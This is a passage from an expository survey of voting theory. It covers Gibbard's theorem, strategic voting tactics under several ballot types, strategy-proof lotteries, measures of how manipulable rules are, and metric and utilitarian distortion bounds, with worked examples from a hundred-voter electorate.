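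## How each ballot can be used strategically

Scores can show how strongly voters feel only if voters report them honestly, and voters who want a particular winner may have a reason to misreport them. Voters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences when they give single marks or rankings. In the first electorate of the hundred-voter example, the 25 voters who like B best also prefer C to A. If they mark B, A wins with 40 marks, but if they mark C instead, C wins with 60.

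In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that probably no voting procedure could rule out strategic votes like these. Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied procedures called game forms. In a game form, each person chooses an action from a list, and the combination of actions determines the outcome without any element of chance. In an election, the list contains every way of filling in the ballot. If S1 is the first voter's list, S2 the second's, and so on, and X is the set of possible winners, a game form is a function

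g: S1 × S2 × ... × Sn → X.

The items on the lists can be crosses, rankings, scores or anything else, so the theorem covers every kind of ballot. It uses three definitions:

- A ballot is dominant for a voter if no other ballot would ever give that voter a better result, whatever the other voters do.
- A game form is straightforward if every voter always has a dominant ballot, whatever that voter's preferences are.
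- A dictator is a voter who can bring about any possible outcome by choosing the right ballot.

Gibbard proved that in any voting system with at least three possible winners and no dictator, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how other people vote. Majority voting between two candidates avoids this problem, because voting for the candidate you prefer can never hurt you.

The proof relies on Arrow's theorem, and *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) sets it out in steps. We start with a straightforward game form and, for each ranking a voter might have, choose a ballot that is dominant for someone with that ranking. Replacing each ranking with its dominant ballot lets us treat the game form as a rule that picks a winner from rankings. To compare two candidates, we move both to the top of every ranking, keep each voter's order of the two, and arrange the rest in one fixed order. Whichever of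 the two wins is placed higher in the collective ordering. Gibbard showed that this ordering meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case of Gibbard's theorem for rankings. If a rule for rankings has at least three possible winners and no dictator, in some election a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard derived this as a corollary, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

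This version depends on knowing which ballot is honest. A voter with a strict preference order has one honest ranking but may have several honest approval ballots. In the first electorate, for example, A's supporters could honestly approve A alone or both A and B. Neither ballot is dominant, so approval voting isn't straightforward, even though a voter choosing among three candidates never has to approve one candidate while leaving out a better one. Gibbard's more general theorem covers this case because it doesn't depend on identifying an honest ballot.

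Both theorems show only that a strategic vote can sometimes help, not that voters can often find one. They also assume that voters can have any preferences. If every ranking had to fit a known line from A through B to C, so that nobody ranked B last, no voter could gain by misreporting their ranking under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if a rule is strategy-proof on a restricted set of preferences and meets several other conditions, including Arrow's independence, it must be majority rule.

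### Tactics in the first electorate

The next table shows one tactic under each of five rules.

| Rule | Honest winner | Tactic | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | B's 25 supporters mark C | C |
| Instant-runoff voting | C | 8 of A's supporters move B from second to first | B |
| Borda count | B | A's 40 supporters move B from second to last | C |
| Score voting | B | A's and C's supporters cut B to 0 | A |
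| Majority judgment | B | A's and C's supporters cut B to 0 | C |

Under plurality, the tactic is to desert a favourite who can't win. C's 35 supporters could do this instead of B's 25, and B would then beat A by 60 to 40. Each group would like the other to switch, but if both do, B gets 35 votes, C gets 25, and A wins with 40.

Instant-runoff voting can also reward voters for not ranking their favourite first. If everyone votes honestly, A has 40 first places, B has 25 and C has 35. B drops out and C wins, which is the worst result for A's supporters. If eight of them rank B first instead, A has 32 first places, B has 33 and C has 35. A then drops out, and B beats C by 65 to 35. Under this rule, voters can list a second choice without hurting their favourite, but they may have to rank that second choice first to keep it from being eliminated.

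Under the Borda count, the usual tactic is burying, which means ranking a strong rival last. This backfires in the first electorate. If A's supporters bury B, the points they take from B go to C, who wins with 135 points to B's 85 and A's 80. If C's supporters bury B, A wins. No group of voters in this electorate can get a winner they prefer by changing their Borda ballots.

Burying can work in the third electorate, where honest voting gives B 125 points, A 105 and C 70. If x of A's 40 supporters bury B, B falls to 125 − x points, C rises to 70 + x and A stays at 105. A therefore wins if between 21 and 34 of them bury B, but C wins if more than 35 do. A campaign that recommended this tactic would need to know how many people would follow its advice. Borda reportedly told critics that his method was "intended only for honest men" (Shah, *CSC304 L15*).

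Under score voting, A's and C's supporters can hurt B without reversing any candidates.

| Who cuts B to 0 | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 450 | 740 | 425 | B |
| Only A's supporters | 450 | 460 | 425 | B |
| Only C's supporters | 450 | 530 | 425 | B |
| Both groups | 450 | 250 | 425 | A |

Neither group can defeat B on its own. If both cut B's score, A wins. C's supporters score A at 0 and B at 6, so they should leave B's score unchanged if they expect A's supporters to cut it. B's supporters can also respond by cutting A from 2 to 0, in which case C wins by 425 to 400.

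Exaggeration has less effect on medians. Under majority judgment, if only A's supporters cut B's score to 0, B's median falls from 7 to 6. If both groups do so, B's median falls to 0 and C wins with a median of 3 to A's 2, so this time A's supporters regret exaggerating.

### Approving with an eye on the front-runners

Approval voters have to decide where to stop marking names. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, found a rule for voters who know which two candidates are likely to come first and second. They should approve everyone they prefer to the expected leader, and approve the leader only if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up.

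The rule is based on which ties are most likely, because a single ballot matters only if the result is extremely close. Laslier assumes a small chance that officials miss any given mark. In a large electorate, a tie between the leader and the challenger is then far more likely than any other tie for first place. Every other candidate's most likely tie is with the leader. The rule always produces an honest ballot.

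Suppose voters in the first electorate expect B to lead and A to come second. A's supporters mark only A, and B's supporters mark only B. C's supporters mark both C and B, to keep A out. The result is 60 for B, 40 for A and 35 for C, which is the order voters expected.

B is the Condorcet winner. Laslier proves that the leader always is when voters follow the rule and their expectations are right. In that case, the leader's approvals come from everyone who prefers the leader to the challenger, and every other candidate's approvals come from everyone who prefers that candidate to the leader. The leader therefore beats the challenger head to head, and beats each of the others by even more.

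This result is encouraging for approval voting, but it depends on voters sharing accurate expectations. Brams and Fishburn gave an example in which voters keep changing their ballots in response to new polls and never stop, even though there is a Condorcet winner. Richard Niemi, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that having several honest ballots "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". Voters who follow Laslier's rule still have to think strategically, though the rule makes it easier.

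### Why strategic scores go to the ends of the scale

A score ballot gives A's supporters eleven possible scores for B, but in a large election a strategic voter has little use for the nine in the middle. An extra point for B helps these voters if B is nearly tied with C, and hurts them if B is nearly tied with A. Let p be the probability that one point decides between B and C, and q the probability that it decides between A and B. For a voter with utilities of 10, 7 and 0, each point given to B is worth

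7p − 3q.

If 7p − 3q is positive, the voter should give B all ten points, and if it is negative, none. A score of 7 is as good as the extremes only if 7p equals 3q.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, generalise this to additive rules, under which officials simply add up the points from each ballot. They call a ballot extremal if it doesn't amount to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other ballots. Scores of 10, 7 and 0 are such a mixture:

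(10, 7, 0) = 0.7 × (10, 10, 0) + 0.3 × (10, 0, 0).

Under score voting, the extremal ballots contain only 10s and 0s, with at least one of each, so they are approval ballots with each approval worth ten points. Under cumulative voting, the extremal ballots give all ten points to one candidate, as a single mark does. A ballot that gives 6 points to A, 4 to B and 0 to C is a mixture of giving all ten to A and giving all ten to B.

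Nuñez and Laslier prove that two additive rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same except for scale. If all voters are strategic, score voting therefore reduces to approval voting, and cumulative voting reduces to plurality. Two rules that give points by position, such as plurality and the Borda count, are equivalent only if they have the same extremal ballots.

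The theorem doesn't cover STAR or majority judgment, because neither just adds up points. It also assumes everyone votes strategically, so score voting and approval voting can still elect different candidates if many voters are honest.

In a small electorate, a middle score can be the best choice. Suppose a committee member has utilities of 10 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. She gives A a 10 and C a 0, and thinks the other members' totals could be either of the two sets in the table.

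| Other members' totals | Member gives B 0 | Member gives B 6 | Member gives B 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 15, C 20 | C wins | B wins | B wins |
| A 17, B 20, C 0 | A wins | A wins | B wins |

A score of 6 gives the member the better available winner in both cases, and neither extreme score does. Voters in a large election can't predict the gaps this precisely, so the sixth point is worth about as much to them as the first. Even in small electorates, extra grades may not matter much, since a related paper, *Overstating*, finds that adding them doesn't significantly change which candidates can win.

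### Rules that reward honest scores

A different rule might give voters a reason to report their utilities honestly, but it would have to be either inefficient or a dictatorship. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) prove this in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* for voters who know their own utilities, which run from 0 to 1, but know only the probabilities of everyone else's. In their model, a rule is efficient if no other rule would raise some voters' expected utility without lowering anyone else's, and it gives voters a reason to be honest if each voter does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

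The proof shows that an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one voter has all the weight, some voter has a positive weight of no more than half the total. That voter can always do better by reporting 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst. The theorem allows voters' utilities to be correlated and holds even with two options.

A rule that gives voters no reason to lie has to leave out some information about strength of preference, and with two options it usually has to leave out all of it. If reporting a strong preference for a reform gave it a better chance of passing than reporting a weak one, every supporter would report a strong preference. Azrieli and Kim proved in 2014 that if voters' utilities are independent, the best such rules are weighted majorities, which use only the side each voter is on. Schmitz and Tröger found that a better rule can exist when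 utilities are correlated.

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, found another exception. Weighted majority voting requires knowing whose vote is whose, which an anonymous election doesn't allow. In their example, three people vote on a reform that is worth either 10 or −100 to each of two high-stakes voters and either 1 or −1 to the third, with equal probability. Among anonymous rules that count only votes for and against, requiring unanimity does best, with an expected total benefit of 21/8, or about 2.6.

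A rule that uses the numbers can raise this to 5 by also passing the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1. The two voters who report 10 are the ones with the most at stake. To keep everyone honest, the rule also passes the reform after two combinations of reports that honest voters would never produce, one of which is three reports of −100. Azrieli and colleagues prove that a similar rule works if each voter has a small chance of having any of the other values.

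Such an exception can exist for any group of three or more voters, but it isn't a practical argument for scored ballots in public elections, because the rule depends on everyone knowing the exact probabilities. If honest voting had to be each voter's best strategy whatever the others did, scores would again be useless with two options.

With three or more options, honest voters can reveal more, because they can trade some of their favourite's chance of winning for a better chance for their second choice. Kikuchi and Koriyama report that Kim (2017) found an honest rule, meaning one that gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, with higher total utility than any rule based on rankings. The rule can take into account that a voter places B 70% of the way from C to A, but not how much that voter cares about the election overall. However, according to Azrieli and colleagues, Ehlers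 and others proved in 2020 that any honest rule that also meets a continuity condition must be ordinal.

### Honest ballots through lotteries

If an electoral system uses chance to choose the winner, voting honestly can be each voter's best strategy whatever other voters do. One method draws a ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite. In the first electorate, this would give A a 40% chance of winning, C 35% and B 25%. Another method draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them, which would give B a two-thirds chance and C one third.

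Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof lottery based on rankings is a mixture of schemes in which only one voter can affect the result and schemes in which only two candidates can win. If the lottery must never elect a candidate when everyone prefers another, it has to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's first choice. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the main result to any ballot with a finite number of possible answers, such as scores from 0 to 10.

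Even a lottery that consults one random voter can use that voter's scores. Suppose the voter scores the favourite at 1, the least-liked candidate at 0 and the other at s. Officials could then use these probabilities:

- (4 − s²)/6 for the favourite
- (1 + 2s)/6 for the middle candidate
- (1 − s)²/6 for the least-liked candidate

If the voter's real utility for the middle candidate is u, the expected utility is (4 − s² + u + 2us)/6, which is highest when the reported score s equals u. An honest supporter of A would report 0.7 for B in the first electorate, giving A a 58.5% chance of winning, B 40% and C 1.5%, and 0.1 in the second, giving A 66.5%, B 20% and C 13.5%. A higher score for B raises B's chance partly by reducing A's, so the voter has no reason to exaggerate.

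*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) uses a lottery of this type to compare ordinal and cardinal rules with three candidates and many voters. It scales each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then measures the share of the best candidate's total utility that a strategy-proof rule can guarantee on average. The best rule based on rankings guarantees somewhere between 61.6% and 64.1%. Mixing the score-based lottery with a random choice of one voter's favourite guarantees more than 66%. Scores therefore help only a little, and few people would accept a public election in which one randomly chosen ballot could decide the result.

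### Measuring how manipulable rules are

Every practical voting rule that doesn't involve chance is open to strategic voting, so researchers have tried to measure how vulnerable each rule is. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) cites Green-Armytage's comparison of eight systems and five kinds of manipulation, in which the Borda count did worst and minimax was among the better rules. Two papers from 2026 use different measures and reach nearly opposite conclusions about the Borda count and instant-runoff voting.

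*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) studies how often a group of voters could all get a result they prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. In the model, each voter adopts a shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. For each rule, a large electorate is almost certainly manipulable if θ is below a threshold and almost certainly safe if it is above. The next table gives these thresholds, calculated from Durand's formulas. A lower threshold is better because the rule is then safe for a wider range of θ.

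| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runoff between the top two | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Copeland | Depends on how ties are broken | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Coombs | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Bucklin | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |

Instant-runoff voting resists strategic voting well because elections often have a candidate with more than an average share of first places in every possible set of remaining candidates that includes them. Suppose c is such a candidate and some voters want to elect d instead. While d remains, anyone who ranks c first among the remaining candidates prefers c to d, so has no reason to help elect d. c therefore keeps an above-average share and can't be eliminated before d, so d can't win.

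The model is very simple, but it predicted the order of most rules well when Durand tested it on film ratings from Netflix and rankings from political elections. The main exceptions were Coombs and Bucklin. Instant-runoff voting was manipulable in less than 12% of the Netflix cases, whatever the number of candidates. All these figures count opportunities for manipulation, not attempts, and assume that a group can coordinate without anyone else responding. The order also doesn't hold in every election. The first electorate, for example, is manipulable under instant-runoff voting but not under the Borda count.

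Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, instead compare lying with voting honestly and bringing like-minded friends to the polls. They ask how many extra copies of the honest ballot would always be enough to match or beat the best lie. Here is their example with 101 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, D, A |
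| 25 | C, D, A, B |
| 49 | D, C, B, A |

D wins under both the Borda count and instant-runoff voting if everyone votes honestly. If Alice moves C to first place on her ballot, C wins under both. Under the Borda count, D originally leads C by 225 points to 224, so two more honest ballots like Alice's would also elect C. Under instant-runoff voting, D would still win with 23 more such ballots. Depending on how officials break ties, changing the winner might take 100 more, enough to give A a majority.

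The worst cases for n voters and m candidates are as follows.

| Rule | Honest votes that one lie can be worth |
|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 |
| Plurality | About n/2 |
| Minimax | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) |
| Instant-runoff voting | n − 1 |
| Copeland | At least n − 2 |

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats all voters alike and lets any candidate win can guarantee a figure below m − 2 for every size of electorate. The Borda count is therefore the best such rule by this measure.

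The two papers are consistent. Groups often have a chance to change the result under the Borda count, but each lie has only slightly more effect than an honest vote. Such chances are much rarer under instant-runoff voting, but one lie can sometimes change who is eliminated and so redirect many other people's votes. Durand's measure seems more useful for a large public election, because parties can organise groups of voters but a single voter can hardly ever tell when one lie would be decisive. Neither paper measures approval voting, score voting, majority judgment or STAR, so they can't show whether rated ballots are more or less manipulable than ranked ones.

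### Is exaggerating as bad as reversing an order?

Supporters of approval and score voting often argue that strategy does less harm on their ballots, because voters can exaggerate without putting a worse candidate above a better one. When A's supporters cut B's score to 0, they put B level with C, which amounts to abstaining from the choice between those two. When they bury B on a Borda ballot, they rank C above B despite thinking C much worse, so burying B could elect C even when C's supporters were honest.

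Critics reply that a false score can distort a result as badly as a false ranking. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example with 99 voters and scores from 0 to 100. If 98 voters score A one point above B and the last voter gives A a 0 and B a 100, B wins by two points. That might be reasonable if the last voter really felt so strongly, but a strategic voter with only a mild preference for B would fill in the same ballot, and officials can't tell the two apart. Treating scores as shares of influence would make both ballots legitimate, but, as explained earlier, the highest total would then no longer show which candidate is best for voters.

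Exaggeration can also leave everyone worse off. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) studies groups, such as US states, that can divide their voting weight between two options. Each group does best by putting all its weight on the option that most of its members prefer, whatever the other groups do. But if no group has half the total weight, another way of dividing the weights would make every group better off. Voters who score the options face a similar problem. They might all gain in the long run if everyone reported weak preferences as weak, but each has a reason to exaggerate.

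The first electorate gives little reason to judge a tactic by whether it reverses a voter's true order of preference. Under instant-runoff voting, eight voters ranked B above their real favourite, which changed the winner from C to B, the candidate with the highest total utility. Under score voting, 75 voters kept the candidates in their true order, apart from ties, and changed the winner from B to A, whom 60 of the hundred voters like least.

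## How good a winner each kind of ballot can find

Even if every voter is honest, a rule can elect a candidate who is worse for the voters than another, because the ballots leave information out. In the first electorate of the hundred-voter example, instant-runoff voting elects C, whose total utility is 425, although B's is 740, which is 1.74 times as high. Officials who have only the rankings can't calculate this ratio, but they can work out how large it could be.

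Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced this worst-case ratio in 2006 and called it distortion. A rule's distortion is the highest ratio it could produce in any election, so a rule with a distortion of 1 would always elect the best candidate.

### Utilities and distances

In the utilitarian version of distortion, each voter's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1. If U(x) is the total utility of candidate x, the distortion of electing w is the largest value of

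U(best candidate) / U(w)

among all the utilities that fit the ballots.

In the metric version, voters and candidates are points in a space, which might represent their positions on political issues. A voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them, and voters rank nearer candidates higher. If D(x) is the total distance from all voters to candidate x, the distortion of electing w is the largest value of

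D(w) / D(best candidate).

Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, explain why the numbers need some restriction. Suppose two voters disagree about two candidates, and the rule elects the first voter's favourite. Without a restriction, the first voter might hardly mind losing while the second minds a great deal, so the ratio could be as large as we like. In the utilitarian version, the fixed sum of 1 prevents this. The metric version relies on the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If the first voter is close to both candidates, the candidates are close to each other, so the second voter can't be near one and far from the other.

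Both restrictions depend on comparing one voter's gains and losses with another's. The fixed sum gives every voter the same total utility, much as relative utilitarianism gives every voter the same range, and the metric version treats a unit of distance as equally bad for everyone. Ordinalists who reject such comparisons have no reason to accept either measure.

The choice between the two versions also matters. The next table shows the distortion of electing each candidate if officials have only the first electorate's rankings.

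| Winner | Utilitarian distortion | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.56 | 4.00 |
| B | 5.80 | 2.33 |
| C | 4.86 | 2.73 |

The two measures put the candidates in opposite orders. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) that the utilitarian worst case always arises when each voter gets equal utility from some number of top candidates and none from the rest. A candidate is therefore guaranteed utility only from voters who rank that candidate first. In B's worst case, A's and C's supporters care only about their favourites, and B's 25 supporters like all three candidates equally. A's total utility is then 48.3 and B's is 8.3.

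Second places matter more in the metric version. In B's worst case, A's supporters stand where A does, and the other 60 voters stand midway between A and a point that B and C share. If that point is one unit from A, the total distance is 30 to A and 70 to B. In A's worst case, the 60 voters stand where B and C are and A's supporters stand midway, so the total distance is 80 to A and 20 to B.

Shah (2026) notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that rules designed for one version can do badly in the other. However, Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah have found rules that come close to the best possible guarantee in both.

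### Why rankings can't guarantee better than 3

Suppose 50 voters prefer X to Y, 50 prefer Y to X, and a rule elects X. These rankings are consistent with an electorate in which Y's supporters stand where Y does and X's supporters stand midway between the two candidates. If X and Y are 2 units apart, the voters' total distance to X is 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150, three times their total distance to Y, which is 50 × 1 = 50. If the rule elects Y instead, the mirror image of this electorate gives the same ratio. So no rule that uses only rankings and doesn't involve chance can have a metric distortion below 3.

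In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that a rule called Plurality Matching achieves 3. It elects a candidate w for whom we can match every voter v with a different partner u, so that v likes w at least as much as u's favourite. (Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, describe this matching as a certificate for w.) If o is the best candidate and f is u's favourite, then

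d(v, w) ≤ d(v, f) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, f) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

The first step holds because v likes w at least as much as f. The second is the triangle inequality, and the third holds because u's favourite is at least as close to u as o is. Summing over all voters gives D(w) ≤ 3D(o). The hard part of the proof is showing that such a candidate always exists.

Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing one point from their least favourite candidate who still has any, and the last candidate with points wins. In the first electorate, A starts with 40 points, B with 25 and C with 35. If A's supporters go first, they remove all of C's points and then 5 of B's. The other voters remove A's 40 points before any of B's remaining 20, so B wins.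 B wins here whatever order the voters go in.

Most older rules have weaker guarantees. Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5, and ranked pairs has a distortion of at least 5. A Condorcet winner's distortion is never above 3, so these two rules can exceed 3 only when no candidate beats all the others head-to-head.

### When officials know less than the rankings

The table shows the lowest metric distortion that a rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee, depending on what officials know, where m is the number of candidates.

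| What officials know | Best guarantee | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | 2m − 1 | 19 |
| First and second choices | m − 1, for six or more candidates | 9 |
| Top k choices | Between (2m − k)/k and 6m/k + 1 | Between 3 and 13 if k = 5 |
| Approvals, after a poll of first choices | 2 + √5 | 4.24 |
| Head-to-head vote counts | Between 3.18 and 3.83 | At most 3.83 |
| Complete rankings | 3 | 3 |

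If officials know only first choices, a candidate with a share p of them has a distortion of 2/p − 1. In the first electorate, A has 40% of the first choices, so its distortion is 2/0.4 − 1 = 4. With m candidates, the plurality winner might have only 1/m of the first choices, which gives a distortion of 2m − 1.

Adding a second choice to the ballot more than halves the worst case when there are at least six candidates. For smaller elections, Sun and Zhu also give exact figures of 3.83 with four candidates and 4.12 with five, compared with 7 and 9 for first choices alone. Ballots that limit the number of ranks still leave a large gap in a crowded race. With 20 candidates and five ranks, the number New York City allows, no rule can guarantee better than 7.

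Approval voting has no single distortion, because it depends on where voters draw the line. If all voters approve of a fixed number of candidates, the distortion has no upper limit. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, suggest publishing a poll of first choices before the election. Voters then go down their own rankings, approving candidates until the approved ones together have at least a fraction k of the first choices in the poll. The distortion is

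max((2 − k)/k, (3 − k)/(1 − k)),

which is lowest, at 2 + √5, when k is about 38%. Frank and Peters prove that no other anonymous way of using approvals and such a poll can do better.

In the first electorate, a poll would show 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C. With k at 38%, A's supporters approve only A, while everyone else approves both B and C, who tie with 60 approvals each. With k at 50%, A's supporters also have to approve B, who wins with 100. The guarantee is weaker at 50%, where the distortion is 5, so the setting with the better guarantee doesn't always give the clearer result. Voters would need to follow the instructions even when drawing the line elsewhere suited them better.

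Pierczyński and Skowron found that if voters approve every candidate within the ideal distance for the election, the distortion is at most 11/3, or about 3.67. But nobody could calculate that distance from rankings.

Head-to-head counts are nearly as useful as complete rankings. Rules in Fishburn's classes C1 and C2 use only these counts. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, prove that the best such rule has a distortion between 3.18 and 3.83. Discarding everything else on the ballots therefore worsens the worst case, but much less than discarding second choices does.

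### Rankings and a few numerical questions

Utilitarian distortion grows with the number of candidates, m, even if voters rank them all. Under plurality, it is at most m². The winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each of those voters gives the winner a utility of at least 1/m, so the winner's total utility from n voters is at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, report that no deterministic rule can improve on the order of m².

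Ebadian and colleagues calculated the exact figures for small elections. The table covers rules that give points for each position.

| Candidates | Best rule without chance | Best rule that draws the winner in proportion to points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 |

With three candidates, no rule that avoids chance has lower distortion than plurality. The Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. Suppose three voters rank four candidates in the orders ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. B wins the Borda count with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. But if each voter cares only about their favourite, B's total utility is zero, while every other candidate's is positive.

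Asking voters for a few numbers as well as a ranking reduces distortion a lot. One question is enough to reduce it from the order of m² to m, where m is the number of candidates, without requiring utilities to add up to 1. Suppose officials ask each voter how much their favourite is worth to them, add up the answers for each candidate, and elect the candidate with the highest sum. If all the answers add up to T, the winner's total utility is at least T/m. The best candidate's total utility is at most T, because nobody gets more from that candidate than from their favourite.

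More questions reduce the distortion further. Amanatidis and colleagues, in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), found that with m candidates, on the order of (log m)² questions are enough to keep the distortion below a constant that doesn't depend on m. They needed on the order of log m questions to reduce it to the order of √m. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of the field, reported a conjecture that a fixed number of questions would be enough for √m. Shah reports that Ebadian and Shah have since shown that a fixed number q of questions keeps the distortion on the order of m^(1/q) or less, so two are enough for √m.

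Officials learn more from some questions than from others. In the hundred-voter example, asking voters to score their favourite would not help, because everyone gives their favourite a 10. Asking them to score their second choice would distinguish the first two electorates, since the answers are 7, 6 and 3 in one and 1, 1 and 9 in the other.

Officials could also replace the ranking with a better-designed question. Mandal and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a utilitarian distortion of d requires on the order of m/d bits from each voter, ignoring logarithmic factors. A complete ranking takes more bits than that and guarantees only a distortion of m². Rankings are therefore an inefficient way to collect information about utilities, though a voter may find ranking easier than answering a question designed to save bits.

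A full score ballot has a distortion of 1 by definition if the scores are the voters' true utilities. This makes distortion a favourable test for cardinal ballots, because it accounts for information missing from the ballot but not for voters' errors and exaggerations. With the exaggerated scores described earlier, for example, score voting elects A in the first electorate, the same winner as plurality.

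### Ranking with marked strong preferences

Voters can also give officials some of this information by marking the large gaps in their rankings. Abbaszadeh and colleagues call a preference strong if the voter's distance to the preferred candidate is at most α times the distance to the next one.

If voters must mark every strong preference, the proof that 3 is the limit no longer works. Suppose α is 1/2. In the worst case for X, Y's supporters are at the same point as Y, so they must mark a strong preference. X's supporters are equally far from both candidates, so they don't. Officials can see the difference and elect Y. But if both groups mark strong preferences, officials can still elect the worse candidate. For example, X's supporters might be a third of the way from X to Y, and Y's supporters at Y. Electing X would then make the total distance twice what it would be with Y.

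With more candidates, most of this gain can disappear. Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least

1 + 2 max(α, (1 − α^k)/(1 + α^k)),

where k is half the number of candidates, rounded down. With α at 1/2 this is 2 for two candidates but 2.88 for ten. Their own rule does much better than 3 if every voter marks a strong preference near the top of the ballot. They think many voters would, because people often like a few candidates and dislike the rest.

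If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee on distortion is still 3, because voters may mark nothing, which leaves officials with plain rankings and the original two-candidate problem. But officials should use any marks that voters make. With ten candidates and α at 1/2, ignoring those marks increases the distortion by a factor of at least 2.8 in some elections.

### Rules that use chance

Rules that use chance can have a lower distortion, measured by the winner's expected total distance. In the example with X and Y, a coin toss gives an expected total distance of (150 + 50)/2 = 100, which is twice the minimum instead of three times. Choosing a random voter's favourite has a distortion just below 3, which approaches 3 as the electorate grows. In 2024 Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the first rule whose distortion stays clearly below 3, and the lowest known distortion fell quickly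 in 2026.

| Work | Metric distortion at most |
|---|---|
| Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2024) | 2.753 |
| Frank (2026) and Ye (2026), independently | 2.5 |
| Shah (2026) | 2.1441 |
| Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) | 2.1248 |

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figure, which improves on the 2.13713 that Ghasemi and colleagues give as the record. Little room for improvement remains, because Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved in 2022 that no rule can guarantee less than 2.1126.

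The first improvements mixed two rules with different weaknesses. One was the maximal lottery, which sets the candidates' chances of winning so that a random voter prefers any given rival to the drawn winner at most half the time. The other was a variant of Plurality Veto that chooses candidates with probability proportional to their average points during the vetoes. Frank's *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) and Ye's *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) combined the two in equal parts. Ye also proved that no mixture of this type can guarantee a distortion below 2.5.

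Shah instead used stable lotteries, as did Cai and colleagues. In the basic version, we draw k candidates from a lottery and ask a random voter to compare a rival with their favourite of the k. The lottery is stable if no rival wins this comparison with a probability above 1/(k + 1). The winner of the election is a single draw from a stable lottery. With k = 2, the distortion is at most 7/3. Shah made the number of draws random, and Cai and colleagues allowed a wider range of stability conditions. Shah obtained the proofs with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues write that the main ideas of their analysis came from that model and GPT-6 Astra.

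These guarantees apply to the average over draws, not to the candidate who takes office. X still wins the coin toss half the time, and X's total distance from the voters may be three times Y's. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove that any candidate whom a maximal lottery might elect has a distortion of at most 8.13. They also point out that voters may be uneasy if every candidate has a chance, even those most people find unacceptable.

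One response is to draw the winner at random from a short list. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates can always guarantee less than 3, but their general proof gives only a very small improvement. No two-candidate lottery can guarantee less than 7/3.

### Average losses

Worst cases may be very rare. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski and colleagues (2023) consider the usual definition of distortion too conservative, and *Beyond the worst case* (2023) notes that worst-case results may not explain why some rules succeed in practice. The alternative is to assume a probability distribution over utilities and calculate the average result.

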